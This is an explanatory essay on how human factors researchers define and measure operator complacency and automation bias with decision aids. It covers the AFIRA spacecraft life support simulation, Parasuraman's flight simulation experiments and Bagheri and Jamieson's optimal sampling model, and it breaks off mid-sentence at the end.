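# Measuring operator complacency with decision support systems: normative models and time pressure

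## What operator complacency is and why its measurement needs a standard

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, an operator is called complacent when they check or monitor an automated system less than the task requires. Typically, a person receives a fault diagnosis from a computer and must decide whether to check it before acting on it. Psychologists and engineers have studied that decision in cockpits, control rooms, luggage screening and pathology. Much of their disagreement is about how much checking the task requires, which researchers must specify in order to measure complacency.

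In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey put 24 engineering students in this position. The students supervised a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system, in which automatic subsystems hold oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within target ranges. Valves can leak or block, and sensors can fail. When a program called AFIRA detects such a fault, it raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the repair steps, which the operator carries out by hand. The repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was correct.

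If AFIRA displays a leak in an oxygen valve, the operator can order the repair at once or first check the tank levels and flow rates that would distinguish a leak from a blocked valve or a broken sensor. Each reading takes a mouse click to open and disappears after ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator has to write down another value every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears. Checking therefore takes time from these tasks, and it usually only confirms what AFIRA displayed.

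AFIRA is a decision support system, or aid. It gives the operator an alarm, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the operator. Suppose AFIRA diagnoses an oxygen leak and the operator needs four readings to be sure of it. An operator who orders the repair after opening only one is complacent. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. An operator with this bias might open all four readings, see that one does not fit a leak, and order the repair anyway. If the real fault was a broken sensor, the operator has made a commission error by following the aid's advice when it was wrong. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, nitrogen begins to leak, AFIRA raises no alarm, and an operator who has opened no readings for several minutes does not notice.

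Dependence is a more neutral word for how far an operator's decisions follow the aid, whether or not that is justified. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe the researcher Joachim Meyer's distinction between two forms of dependence. Compliance is acting when the aid gives a warning, and reliance is taking no action when the aid indicates that all is well. An operator who orders every repair that AFIRA recommends depends on it completely. As long as AFIRA's diagnoses are right, that operator makes no commission errors, and it is not obvious whether he or she is complacent.

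### From accident reports to the laboratory

People in aviation talked about complacency long before anyone measured it. *Complacency*, a review by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 1981 seminar paper in which E. L. Wiener says that complacency makes crews skip through checklists, watch their instruments loosely and leave navigational aids unused. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) printed almost the same list. In both texts complacency is the cause of the lapses, but the lapses are also the only sign of it, so the explanation is circular.

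Investigators have kept using the word "complacency". According to Aerossurance, when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 percent of them. In one of the branch's cases, a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, the team had walked back along a line with trains running that morning without incident, and they did it again after lunch. They all agreed afterwards that they had been complacent. It would be at least as informative to say that they had judged a risk from one lucky trial. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, similarly recommended that investigators drop the label and describe how people perceived a risk and how much of it they tolerated. Her wording is less accusatory, but it still leaves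 open how much risk the track workers should have tolerated.

Early definitions described complacency as a state of mind. One, which the American research organisation MITRE (2021) repeats in its review, refers to an "unjustified assumption" about the state of the system. Experimenters cannot observe an assumption, so the first laboratory studies looked at its presumed effects. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) claimed the first empirical evidence that automation-induced complacency harms performance. But they also found that when monitoring the system was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

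That limit became central to Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the laboratory work, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, restate their three-part definition: a human operator monitors an automated system, does so less often than some optimal or normative rate, and performance suffers as a result.

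The last of these parts, a loss of performance, makes complacency depend on whether the aid fails. If two operators skip the same readings, but one has an aid that is right all day and the other has an aid that fails at noon, only the second suffers a loss of performance. On a strict reading, only the second was complacent, although both behaved identically. Bahner and colleagues avoided this problem by treating complacency as a possible cause of errors and measuring it separately from them. They scored the students' checking over nine faults that AFIRA diagnosed correctly, when nothing had yet gone wrong. On that approach, complacency means checking less than a stated standard requires, and the experiment tests separately whether harm follows.

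The review also connected complacency with automation bias, which had been studied separately. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in work on pilots in a simulated flight, and researchers had mostly discussed it as an error of judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it overlaps with complacency because attention is central to both. An operator who accepts AFIRA's diagnosis without opening a reading has stopped paying attention to the plant, much like a pilot who stops looking at a gauge. But the overlap is not complete. In the spacecraft simulation, one in five of the students who followed a false diagnosis (only three or four people) had opened every reading that could have refuted it, so a failure to check the readings can't explain their mistake.

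### Questionnaires, errors and clicks

The easiest way to study complacency is to ask people about their attitudes. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale in 1993 to measure a person's general inclination to become complacent. Respondents rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Many statements are about everyday machines. One example is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." According to MITRE, 139 undergraduates completed the original version, and another 175 gave similar results. MITRE counts 20 items in the scale, while Merritt and colleagues count 16 and could find only 12 of them in print.

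Merritt and colleagues gave those 12 items to 475 people online. The answers fitted neither the four factors that the scale's developers had reported (confidence, reliance, trust and safety) nor the single factor that many later researchers had used to score the scale. Merritt and colleagues also wrote ten new items, five about using automation to lighten one's workload and five about monitoring it, such as whether constant monitoring is a waste of time. They then asked how closely the respondents would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. Scores on the old scale barely correlated with how closely people expected to monitor (r = −0.08). The correlation was stronger for the new monitoring items (r = −0.38), with people who thought monitoring unnecessary expecting to do less of it.

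This is an improvement, but a modest one, because it relates one set of statements to another. The respondents did no monitoring in the study, and they were ordinary users of automation, not people recruited as pilots or plant operators. A questionnaire can compare people before they sit at a console, which might be useful for selection or training. But it cannot establish that a given person checks too little, because someone who trusts cash machines may still open all four readings.

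Counting the failures that operators miss, or timing how slowly they react to failures, gets closer to what safety officers care about. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993) uses a typical design. Twenty-four people without pilot training steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated flight while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. They caught significantly fewer when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. The count is objective evidence that something in the combination of person and machine has gone wrong.

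A missed failure does not show why the person missed it. A person can miss one while looking at another display that needed attention just then, which is why Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that even a perfect monitor would miss some. Alberdi and colleagues studied radiologists who used a computer program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Some readers made more mistakes on some cases with the program than without it, and complacency could not account for this, since the effects could occur in readers who said that they mistrusted the program. One explanation they propose is false alarms. A program tuned to catch more cancers usually marks more harmless spots too, and a reader who spends time explaining each mark away has less time to search the rest of the image, and so can miss a cancer despite working harder. Reaction times do not show the cause of a delay either, and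 a researcher who calls a reaction "unacceptably slow" has already assumed a standard for how fast it should have been.

Within a single experiment, too, operators' errors may not reflect how much they check. When AFIRA first failed to report a fault, some students noticed and others did not, but Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups had been checking. With 23 students left in the analysis, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that errors and checking are independent. It is still a reason to be cautious about inferring complacency from a single missed fault.

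The remaining method is to record the checking itself. The spacecraft simulation hid its readings until the operator clicked on them, so a log file recorded each look. Other researchers have used eye trackers, and Merritt and colleagues report that operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process. However, operators can look at a reading without taking it in, and two research teams failed to cure complacency by moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen. Still, a record of clicks or fixations measures the checking that the definition refers to, including on the many occasions when the aid is right.

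A record like this can show that one group checked more than another, but not whether either checked enough. Between alarms, students who had experienced AFIRA's missed alarms in training opened about 19 readings a minute, and those the experimenters had only warned opened about 14. For the diagnoses, however, Bahner and colleagues listed the readings an operator should open to verify each one. Each student's verification score was the share of those readings the student opened.

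### What an operator ought to look at

Such a list is a simple normative model, an explicit account of what an operator ought to check, or how often, given the task and its trade-offs. Moray used such models to sort operators into three classes. A complacent operator samples less than the model requires, a sceptical one samples more, and a eutactic one samples at the optimal rate. Excessive checking is also a fault, because someone who reopens the oxygen readings every few seconds has less time to monitor the nitrogen.

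Researchers have built their models on different standards, and the same operator can meet one and fail another. One standard is how often the operator should check for problems. It suits the periods between alarms, and it depends on how quickly a problem can develop. If a leak can push cabin pressure out of range within a minute, checking every five minutes is not enough, however reliable the aid has been.

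Another standard uses a model that lists the necessary parameters, meaning the values an operator must see to confirm a diagnosis and rule out its rivals. For example, if a leak and a broken sensor would produce the same oxygen reading but different tank levels, the operator must check the tank level. The necessary parameters depend on logic and plant design, not on the aid's track record or the operator's workload. This makes the standard clear and easy to score, but also strict, because an operator with an almost perfect aid and two other tasks must open exactly as many readings as one with a poor aid and no other tasks.

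A standard of cost asks whether looking is worth it. Let *p* be the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always exposes a wrong diagnosis, checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that AFIRA is wrong once in twenty times and that a full check takes 20 seconds. If a mistaken repair only wastes the 60 seconds it takes, the expected loss from not checking is 3 seconds, and the operator should skip the check. If it leads to ten minutes of trouble with the cabin air, the expected loss is 30 seconds, and the operator should check. This calculation is hard to apply because operators seldom know *p*, and someone has to decide how many clicks of checking it is worth to avoid a minute of bad air.

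The choice of standard has already changed a conclusion about real data. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a model of how efficiently people divide their attention to published results from a flight simulation. Participants who worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimum. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the explanation that complacency caused their poor monitoring.

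These standards disagree most under time pressure, when the operator has less time than they would otherwise take. Time pressure doesn't change which parameters are necessary, but it raises *c*, because each second spent checking is taken from something more urgent. An operator who skips two of the four oxygen readings while an alarm is running elsewhere is complacent by the standard of what must be seen, but may have done the right thing by the standard of cost.

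## Optimal monitoring in a flight simulation with one automated task

How often an operator should look at a display depends on how long a problem stays visible and what else needs watching. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues inferred from a flight simulation that operators were complacent, without first working out how often they should have looked. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto calculated this about ten years later and came to doubt that complacency was the right explanation.

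### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports experiments in which 40 people worked at a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The screen had a window for each of three tasks. In the steering window, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the fuel window, they switched pumps on and off to hold two main tanks at a set level. In the third window, an automated system monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

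The pointers on the gauges wavered around the middle of the scale. In a malfunction, a pointer began to waver around a different point. Normally the automation detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shift and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

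*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the automation caught 14 of them in every block (87.5 percent) and left two for the person to find. For others, it caught nine (56.25 percent) and left seven. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

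Participants with constant reliability caught about as many failures as those with changing reliability in the first block, but significantly fewer in every later block. After the fourth block, the changing-reliability group was catching more than 80 percent of failures, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes to imitate a total breakdown. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still did worse than the changing-reliability group.

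Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. Someone who encounters a device in a fixed routine forms a view of it early, and each similar encounter confirms that view. The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations, which left complacency. The two groups reacted equally fast, and they had detected malfunctions equally well when they did the task by hand. The constant-reliability group did not steer or manage fuel any better, so it had apparently not moved its effort to those tasks. Within that group, it made no difference whether the automation missed two failures per block or seven.

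The argument by elimination could be wrong if it missed an alternative explanation, and the experiment did not record where participants looked. The instructions also make it hard to say how much looking was too little. Before the automated phase, the experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel, though they added that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. A participant who seldom looked at the gauges was therefore partly following instructions. Everyone heard the same instructions, so they cannot explain the difference between the groups.

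Participants also had incomplete information about how often the automation failed, because a failure they missed cleared by itself while the green light stayed on. If the automation fails twice in ten minutes and a participant catches one failure in three, the participant sees a failure about once every 15 minutes, although one occurs every five. The participant would then overestimate the automation's reliability, but this would be a reasonable inference from the failures they saw.

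*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer simulation of human performance based on networks of simple connected units. The simulation reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the influence of changing reliability. This suggests that the pattern could arise without any attitude, such as self-satisfaction, on the operator's part, although a model that fits already known results is weak evidence about people's mental processes.

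### Missing a failure while looking often enough

Moray and Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that even a perfect monitor would miss some failures, and simple arithmetic shows how large the effect can be.

Take a fault that stays visible for ten seconds and an operator who glances at the gauge every 20 seconds. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment, it has one chance in two of being over before the next glance. For regular, momentary looks, the chance of seeing a fault is

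*D* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1,

where *D* is how long the fault stays visible and *T* is the time between looks. If other tasks are so urgent that one glance every 20 seconds is the best anyone can do, then a perfect operator misses half the faults. An observer who has only the detection rate would see a careless person.

An operator who looks at irregular intervals is less likely to see a fault than one who looks equally often at regular intervals. If the same operator's glances come at random, with an average of 20 seconds between them, the chance of seeing the fault falls to about 39 percent (1 − e^(−10/20)).

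Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The green light in the flight simulation is a good example of such design, because it signalled that all was well exactly when participants had to act.

An operator who misses failures may be complacent, but to show this, a researcher has to work out the optimal monitoring rate for the task and find that the operator looked less often than that. Moray followed this requirement in a 2003 paper that classed operators as complacent, eutactic or sceptical.

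### How often a display needs a look

For a source that varies continuously, engineers can start from the sampling theorem, which states that an observer must sample a signal more than twice per cycle of its fastest component to reconstruct it. In the 1992 experiment, the fastest component of the disturbance in the steering task had a frequency of 0.064 cycles per second, or one cycle in nearly 16 seconds, so the operator would need to look about every 7.8 seconds. If the disturbance varied twice as fast, the operator would need to look twice as often.

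But this is only a starting point, because the theorem is about reconstructing a signal from a perfect record of samples. An operator with a joystick has to control the target as well as follow it, and every movement of the stick adds uncertainty about where the target will go next. The operator may therefore need to look at the steering window much more often than the theorem requires.

Monitoring the gauges follows a different rule because the operator is waiting for an event. If a fault lasts ten seconds, a look every ten seconds is enough to catch it, provided the operator recognises it at a glance. The required interval does not depend on how often faults occur.

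Neither rule accounts for whether the information is worth having. Looking at the gauges is useful if it may reveal something the operator can correct, but the target may drift away in the meantime. The best rate for checking one window therefore depends on what is happening in the others. To find that rate, a researcher has to measure the consequences of neglecting each window on a common scale.

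### Bagheri and Jamieson's model

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for the same flight simulation. It appeared in 2004 in IFIP's *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*, a volume of conference papers from an international federation of computing societies. Bagheri and Jamieson let *x*, *y* and *z* stand for the number of looks per second at the gauges, the steering window and the fuel window. They assumed that an inexperienced participant needs one second for each look and can look at only one window at a time, so

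*x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1.

Each window has its own cost curve, which depends only on how often the participant looks there. For the gauges, the cost is the share of automation failures that the participant misses. For steering, it is the share of time that the aircraft spends outside its permitted area, and for fuel, the share of time that the fuel level is outside its limits. Each curve starts at 1, when the participant never looks, and falls to 0 at one look per second. Bagheri and Jamieson also made the curves nearly flat at both ends, since a very rare glance hardly helps and a few more looks hardly matter to someone who is already looking constantly. The total cost is

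*C*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *C*₁(*x*) + *C*₂(*y*) + *C*₃(*z*).

The three costs count equally because the participants were told that the tasks were equally important. Missing every failure is therefore as bad as flying outside the permitted area the whole time.

To fit the curves, Bagheri and Jamieson ran a pilot study in which a metronome signaled when to look. Five people steered for five minutes at each of several metronome rates, and three people managed fuel for four ten-minute blocks at each rate. For the gauges, the researchers varied when the looking began and averaged the share of failures missed. The gauge curve agreed closely with additional measurements. The fuel results fluctuated widely because they depended as much on each person's strategy with the pumps as on how often they looked.

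The optimum is the division of looks among the windows that minimizes the total loss. At that point, moving a look from one window to another would lose at least as much as it gained.

| Window | Looks per second, 87.5% reliability | Looks per second, 56.25% reliability | Time between looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 0.232 | 0.228 | about 4.3 seconds |
| Steering | 0.651 | 0.654 | about 1.5 seconds |
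| Fuel | 0.117 | 0.118 | about 8.5 seconds |

Participants could not quite sustain optimal monitoring, because the model assumes that they always look at the screen, but they have to look down at the keyboard to work the pumps. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore used the optimum as a reference point and did not expect participants to reach it.

An operator who looks at the optimal rate, every 4.3 seconds, looks at least twice during each ten-second fault and would miss very few failures. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated that the same operator could also do the other two tasks almost perfectly. Operators in this simulation therefore have enough time to look, so Moray and Inagaki's argument is not an excuse for missing most of the failures.

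### What the eye movements showed

Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to their own earlier repetition of the 1993 experiment. The repetition had 24 participants, who worked through twelve ten-minute blocks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 30 times a second. Of the four groups, one had constant high reliability, one had constant low reliability, and two had reliability that changed, starting high in one and low in the other.

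The constant-high group caught the smallest share of failures and looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups. Its division of attention also scored worst by the model's measure, and the gauges accounted for the whole difference. So far, the results support Parasuraman's diagnosis, and they add evidence about how much participants looked at the gauges to the evidence about missed failures.

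However, three of the four groups fell significantly short of the optimum, and all four tended to look at the steering window too little and the fuel window too much. Since people fell short even on steering, which they did by hand, their shortfall on the gauges may partly reflect the difficulty of dividing attention, or a fault in the model. The model's treatment of the fuel window is a likely fault. It assumes that operators look at regular intervals, but a sensible operator looks more often as a tank nears its limit, as Bagheri and Jamieson themselves point out.

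They rejected complacency because of how the constant-high group's monitoring changed over time. It became more costly over the first three blocks (the first session), then began to improve. By the eighth block it was similar to that of the other groups and was moving towards the optimum. Researchers had expected complacency to develop with long exposure to reliable automation, but these participants' monitoring improved with longer exposure.

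This is a good argument against a steady growth of complacency, but it doesn't show that the participants were never complacent. The constant-high group was complacent in the early blocks when measured against the optimal rate, and the first half hour even fits the expected pattern. None of the participants had used the simulation before, so the later improvement may also come from practice, which could have made steering easier and let them look at the gauges more often.

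The statistics are another reason for some caution. The improvement in overall cost across all groups did not quite reach the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.09). The comparisons with the optimum also seem to count each person's blocks as separate observations, which makes a few people look like a much larger sample.

The group's detection rate stayed significantly below that of the other groups even after its rate of looking had become similar to theirs. Bagheri and Jamieson rightly took this as a reason to measure attention directly, but it also suggests that the average number of looks leaves out something that affects detection. For example, a participant could look at the gauges 14 times a minute, which is the optimal rate, but make all 14 looks in the first half of each minute. Any ten-second fault that began in the next 20 seconds would be over before the participant looked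 again, so about a third of the faults would go unseen. The model would give this participant the same score as one who looked every 4.3 seconds. The participants may also have looked at a shifted pointer without noticing that it had moved.

### Whether reliability should change the optimum

The model gives almost the same rates for automation that leaves two failures in a block and automation that leaves seven. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the optimal strategy should be the same regardless of reliability. This is surprising because most people would check a dependable machine less often than a poor one. The simple rule that checking is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* > *c* also supports checking less often when the probability of failure *p* is smaller.

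The conclusion follows mainly from how the model counts missed failures. Missing all of them gives a total loss of 1, whether there are two or seven, so each miss adds a loss of one half under high reliability and one seventh under low reliability. In the formula, the loss *L* from each miss is inversely proportional to *p*, so their product is constant and the formula does not depend on reliability.

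Suppose instead that every missed failure does the same damage. To catch every failure in a ten-minute block, a participant needs to look at the gauges 60 times, once every ten seconds. As long as looks are at least ten seconds apart, it takes about nine looks to catch each failure when the block has seven failures, and 30 when it has two. A look is therefore worth three and a half times as much when the automation is poor, and an operator with urgent work elsewhere should take that into account.

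How far the best rate would fall depends on how urgent the other work is. In this simulation the fall might be small, because participants had enough time to do all three tasks nearly perfectly. A busier operator would have to take time from the other tasks for each look, so reliability would matter a good deal.

The problem is clearer with more reliable automation. If the automation handled 999 of every 1,000 malfunctions, at the same pace of 16 per block, it would fail about once in ten and a half hours. Under the model, the operator would still have to look every 4.3 seconds, or roughly 8,700 times for one failure. If the automation never failed, there would be no failures to miss, and the required rate would drop from 14 looks a minute to none. Counting the share of failures missed is reasonable for an experiment that scores people on their detection rate, but it is a strange way to plan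 a pilot's work.

The result also depends on the failures being random. No other sign in the simulation warned of a failure, so participants could not look more often when one was more likely. If there were a cue, such as turbulence that made the automation fail more often, looking at regular intervals would no longer be optimal, and the best strategy would depend on how well the cue predicted failures.

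Bagheri and Jamieson mention that the model also omits the effort of looking and finding nothing. For each look, it counts only what the operator may miss in the other windows. Leaving out effort would not produce the result by itself. If each look took a fixed effort, the best rate would fall equally under high and low reliability, as long as the model still counted misses as a share. Effort would make reliability matter more only if each miss carried a fixed penalty.

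Bagheri and Jamieson also suggest that finding a failure rewards the operator for looking. An operator with highly reliable automation gets that reward at most twice in ten minutes, which could explain why the constant-high group looked less. If so, less reliable automation might produce better monitoring. They even question whether the gauges needed automation at all.

Less reliable automation would be a poor way to get more gauge malfunctions corrected. The more reliable version corrects 14 of 16 malfunctions without the participant's help. The less reliable version misses seven, and the participant has to catch five of those to reach the same total. The stronger argument for lower reliability is that a habit of monitoring would help if the automation broke down completely and the operator had to catch every malfunction. But the two experiments had conflicting results on whether lower reliability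 creates that habit. In Bagheri and Jamieson's data, the constant-low group caught a larger share of failures than the constant-high group, while Parasuraman and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two.

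## Checking an automated diagnosis in a simulated life support system

In the flight simulation, participants had to decide when to look, because a gauge could shift at any moment and one glance was enough to notice it. When an aid displays a diagnosis, the operator knows it is time to look and must choose which readings to open before acting. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this choice in AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation in which AFIRA diagnoses leaks, blockages and broken sensors. AutoCAMS was developed from the Cabin Air Management System, a simulation that Hockey and colleagues created to study how stress affects complex work.

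### From alarm to repair

When AFIRA raises an alarm, the operator clicks an icon to acknowledge it, opens a control window to run the faulty subsystem by hand, then opens a maintenance menu and sends the repair order. If the order was right, a success message appears once the repair is finished. The operator then checks that the cabin values are back in their target ranges and switches the alarm off. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, later studied whether it matters how much of this work the aid takes over.

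The operator can order the repair without checking the diagnosis. The readings that would test it are tank levels, gas flow rates and graphs of the past four minutes. The researchers logged mouse clicks, so they could list which of these an operator had opened between acknowledging the alarm and ordering the repair. But having to click for every reading makes checking more work than it is in many control rooms, so people may check less in AutoCAMS than they would at work.

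Checking few readings is a sign of complacency only if the operator knew which ones to check. Someone who cannot tell a leak from a blockage will also miss important readings, and the log will look the same. Bahner and colleagues therefore had good reason to begin with a four-hour session in which the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. In a later experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey taught people to identify seven possible faults without the aid and admitted only those who then passed a 45-minute test.

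### Which readings verify a diagnosis

To list the necessary parameters for a diagnosis, a researcher writes down every possible fault and what each parameter would read if that fault occurred. The researcher then compares the aid's diagnosis with each of the other faults. A parameter is necessary if, without it, at least one other fault would still fit everything the operator had seen.

This constructed example uses a console much simpler than the real one. AFIRA diagnoses a blocked oxygen valve, but four other faults could have set off the alarm.

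| Fault | Tank level | Valve setting | Flow rate | Cabin oxygen, past four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked valve (AFIRA's diagnosis) | full | open | none | falling |
| Empty tank | empty | open | none | falling |
| Control fault | full | shut | none | falling |
| Hole in the cabin wall | full | open | strong | falling |
| Broken flow meter | full | open | none | steady |

Each rival differs from the blocked valve in exactly one reading. The tank level rules out an empty tank, the valve setting rules out a control fault, the flow rate rules out a hole, and the oxygen graph rules out a broken flow meter. All four readings are therefore necessary. The verification score is

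*V* = (necessary parameters opened) / (all necessary parameters).

An operator who opens the tank level, valve setting and flow rate before ordering the repair has opened three of the four readings, which gives a score of 75%. All three agree with AFIRA's diagnosis. They would also agree if the valve were fine and the flow meter were broken, in which case the operator would be repairing the wrong part.

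One advantage of the score is that indiscriminate clicking does not raise it. An operator who opens ten nitrogen readings before repairing the oxygen valve still scores zero. The score's main weakness is that it weights every necessary parameter equally. If tanks on this spacecraft often ran empty and flow meters almost never broke, skipping the tank level would be much riskier than skipping the oxygen graph, but either omission would give a score of 75%.

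The score is also hard to interpret when the diagnosis is wrong. If the operator in the example opens the flow rate first and sees a strong flow, that one reading shows that the valve is not blocked. The operator can then reject the diagnosis with a score of 25% without being complacent. When the diagnosis is right, no reading contradicts it, and the operator needs the full set to rule out every alternative. This is a second reason to score operators' checking only when the diagnosis is correct, as Bahner and colleagues did. The first is that doing so keeps the measure of checking separate from the errors.

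In AutoCAMS, a single reading is often less conclusive than it is in the table. Reichenbach and colleagues describe the relation between parameters as the information that distinguishes similar faults. For instance, a flow rate may look normal until it is compared with the level of the tank that supplies it. An operator who opens both values without comparing them still gets a full score, and later AutoCAMS experiments examined how often this happens.

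### Training with false diagnoses

The Berlin group used the score to test a remedy for complacency. Earlier studies had found that even a single failure can sharply reduce people's trust in an automated system. If complacency comes from too much trust, trainees who experience failures during training should become less complacent than trainees who only hear about them.

To test this, the researchers divided trainees into two groups and warned both that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. AFIRA worked perfectly throughout training for the information group, while the experience group also saw it fail. The comparison therefore measures what experience adds to a warning, but not the effect of the warning itself, because both groups received it.

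Manzey, Bahner and Hüper ran the first experiment of this kind, with 24 participants. The failures in training were false diagnoses. In the test, participants overall opened fewer readings than they needed to verify AFIRA's diagnoses, so they were complacent by the standard of the list. The experience group was less complacent than the information group, as the researchers had expected, but it still opened too few readings.

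The experiment ended with a false diagnosis after a run of correct ones. Participants who followed it, which is a commission error, had checked less beforehand than those who rejected it. Reichenbach and colleagues found the same link in this experiment and two others with the same set-up. The share of participants who made the error ranged from 20 to 75 percent, which is too wide for any of these figures to be a good estimate of how often operators in general would follow a wrong diagnosis.

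An exploratory analysis of the same data produced an unpredicted result. Bahner and colleagues report that the experience group checked more after an alarm but not in the quiet periods, when AFIRA displayed no fault. These trainees had learned to doubt the faults AFIRA displayed but still relied on it to detect them.

### Training with missed alarms

An unexpected pattern in exploratory data may be due to chance, so Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reversed the design, with AFIRA now failing in training by missing alarms. They predicted the opposite result. If the effect of experience is specific to the type of failure, trainees should monitor the system more between alarms and catch more unreported faults, but check diagnoses no better than before.

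Training consisted of three 20-minute units with ten faults in all. In the experience group, AFIRA failed to report two faults and correctly diagnosed the other eight. The students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after every unit, so that nobody could overlook the two missed alarms. In the information group, AFIRA reported and correctly diagnosed all ten.

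Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. AFIRA correctly diagnosed the first nine, the 11th and the 12th. It did not report the 10th or 13th, and it misdiagnosed the 14th. To measure how much students checked the alarm function, the researchers counted the readings each student opened per minute during the two minutes before a fault began. They recorded an omission error if the student had not switched on the alarm mode by the time a cabin value passed the outer boundary of its target range.

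| Measure | Information group | Experience group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission error, first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Omission error, second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Verification score, first nine faults | about 60% in both groups together | no significant difference |
| Commission error, false diagnosis | 74% in both groups together | almost the same share |

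For the first unreported fault, the percentages correspond to eight of the ten people in the information group and two of the eleven in the experience group. Chance would seldom produce a difference this large in such a small experiment (*p* < 0.01). The difference in looking was less certain and only just reached significance. But it did not shrink over the first nine faults, so the effect of the training lasted through a long run in which AFIRA made no mistakes.

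By the second unreported fault, the information group had caught up. Its members had apparently learned about as much from a single missed alarm on the job as the others had from two in training. The training therefore helped only with the first failure. In a real plant, however, the first failure may be the one that does the damage, so it is much safer for operators to experience it in a simulator.

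As in the flight simulation, the number of looks does not fully explain who noticed a failure. Fourteen looks a minute are enough to check each of the five subsystems almost three times, yet most of the information group reacted too late. Some of them may have kept returning to the same few readings. Unlike the verification score, a simple count is not based on a list of readings to check, so a look at a steady temperature counts as much as a look at a falling oxygen level.

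### Who followed the false diagnosis

The groups did not differ in their scores or commission errors, but the two measures were closely related. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened an average of 89 percent of the necessary parameters over the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. The difference was highly significant even though only about six people rejected the diagnosis.

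These scores come from faults that AFIRA diagnosed correctly, so they cannot be a result of noticing the false diagnosis. This makes it plausible that insufficient checking caused the commission errors, and Bahner and colleagues cautiously conclude that complacency is one possible cause. But a student who understood the life support system better than the others might both open the right readings and recognise a contradiction in them. In that case, changing how much a student checked might not have changed whether they made an error. To settle this, an experimenter would have to vary how much people check and see whether commission errors change as a result.

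The students' commission errors were unrelated to how much they looked around between alarms or to whether they had made omission errors. Bahner and colleagues infer that the two kinds of error are independent. The sample is too small to show this directly. Their better evidence is that, across the two experiments, each kind of failure in training changed a different kind of checking.

A score of 60% is well short of what the list requires, but it may have been reasonable when the time spent checking is weighed against the time lost to wrong repairs. One of the 12 diagnoses that AFIRA displayed in the test was wrong, so if a wrong repair wastes only the 60 seconds it takes, a full check is worthwhile only if it takes less than five seconds. A wrong repair also becomes apparent fairly quickly, because the success message does not appear. A student could have ordered each repair immediately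 and opened the readings only if it failed.

This would be a bad strategy in a spacecraft, because the air gets worse while the crew works on the wrong repair. The students also had explicit instructions to cross-check. But they were in a laboratory with two other tasks to do, and some may have worked out that a wrong repair would have little consequence for them.

### Why the effect was so specific

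In the Berlin experiments, distrust of one function apparently did not spread to the other, even though both belong to the same program and a trainee might reasonably conclude from a missed alarm that the whole program was poorly made. In 1996, Muir and Moray had found something like this in another simulated process, where distrust of one function spread to others.

The simplest explanation is that the trainees learned what the evidence supported. The experience group had seen AFIRA miss two faults out of ten, but had never seen it give a wrong diagnosis. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record, puts the chance of a failure next time at

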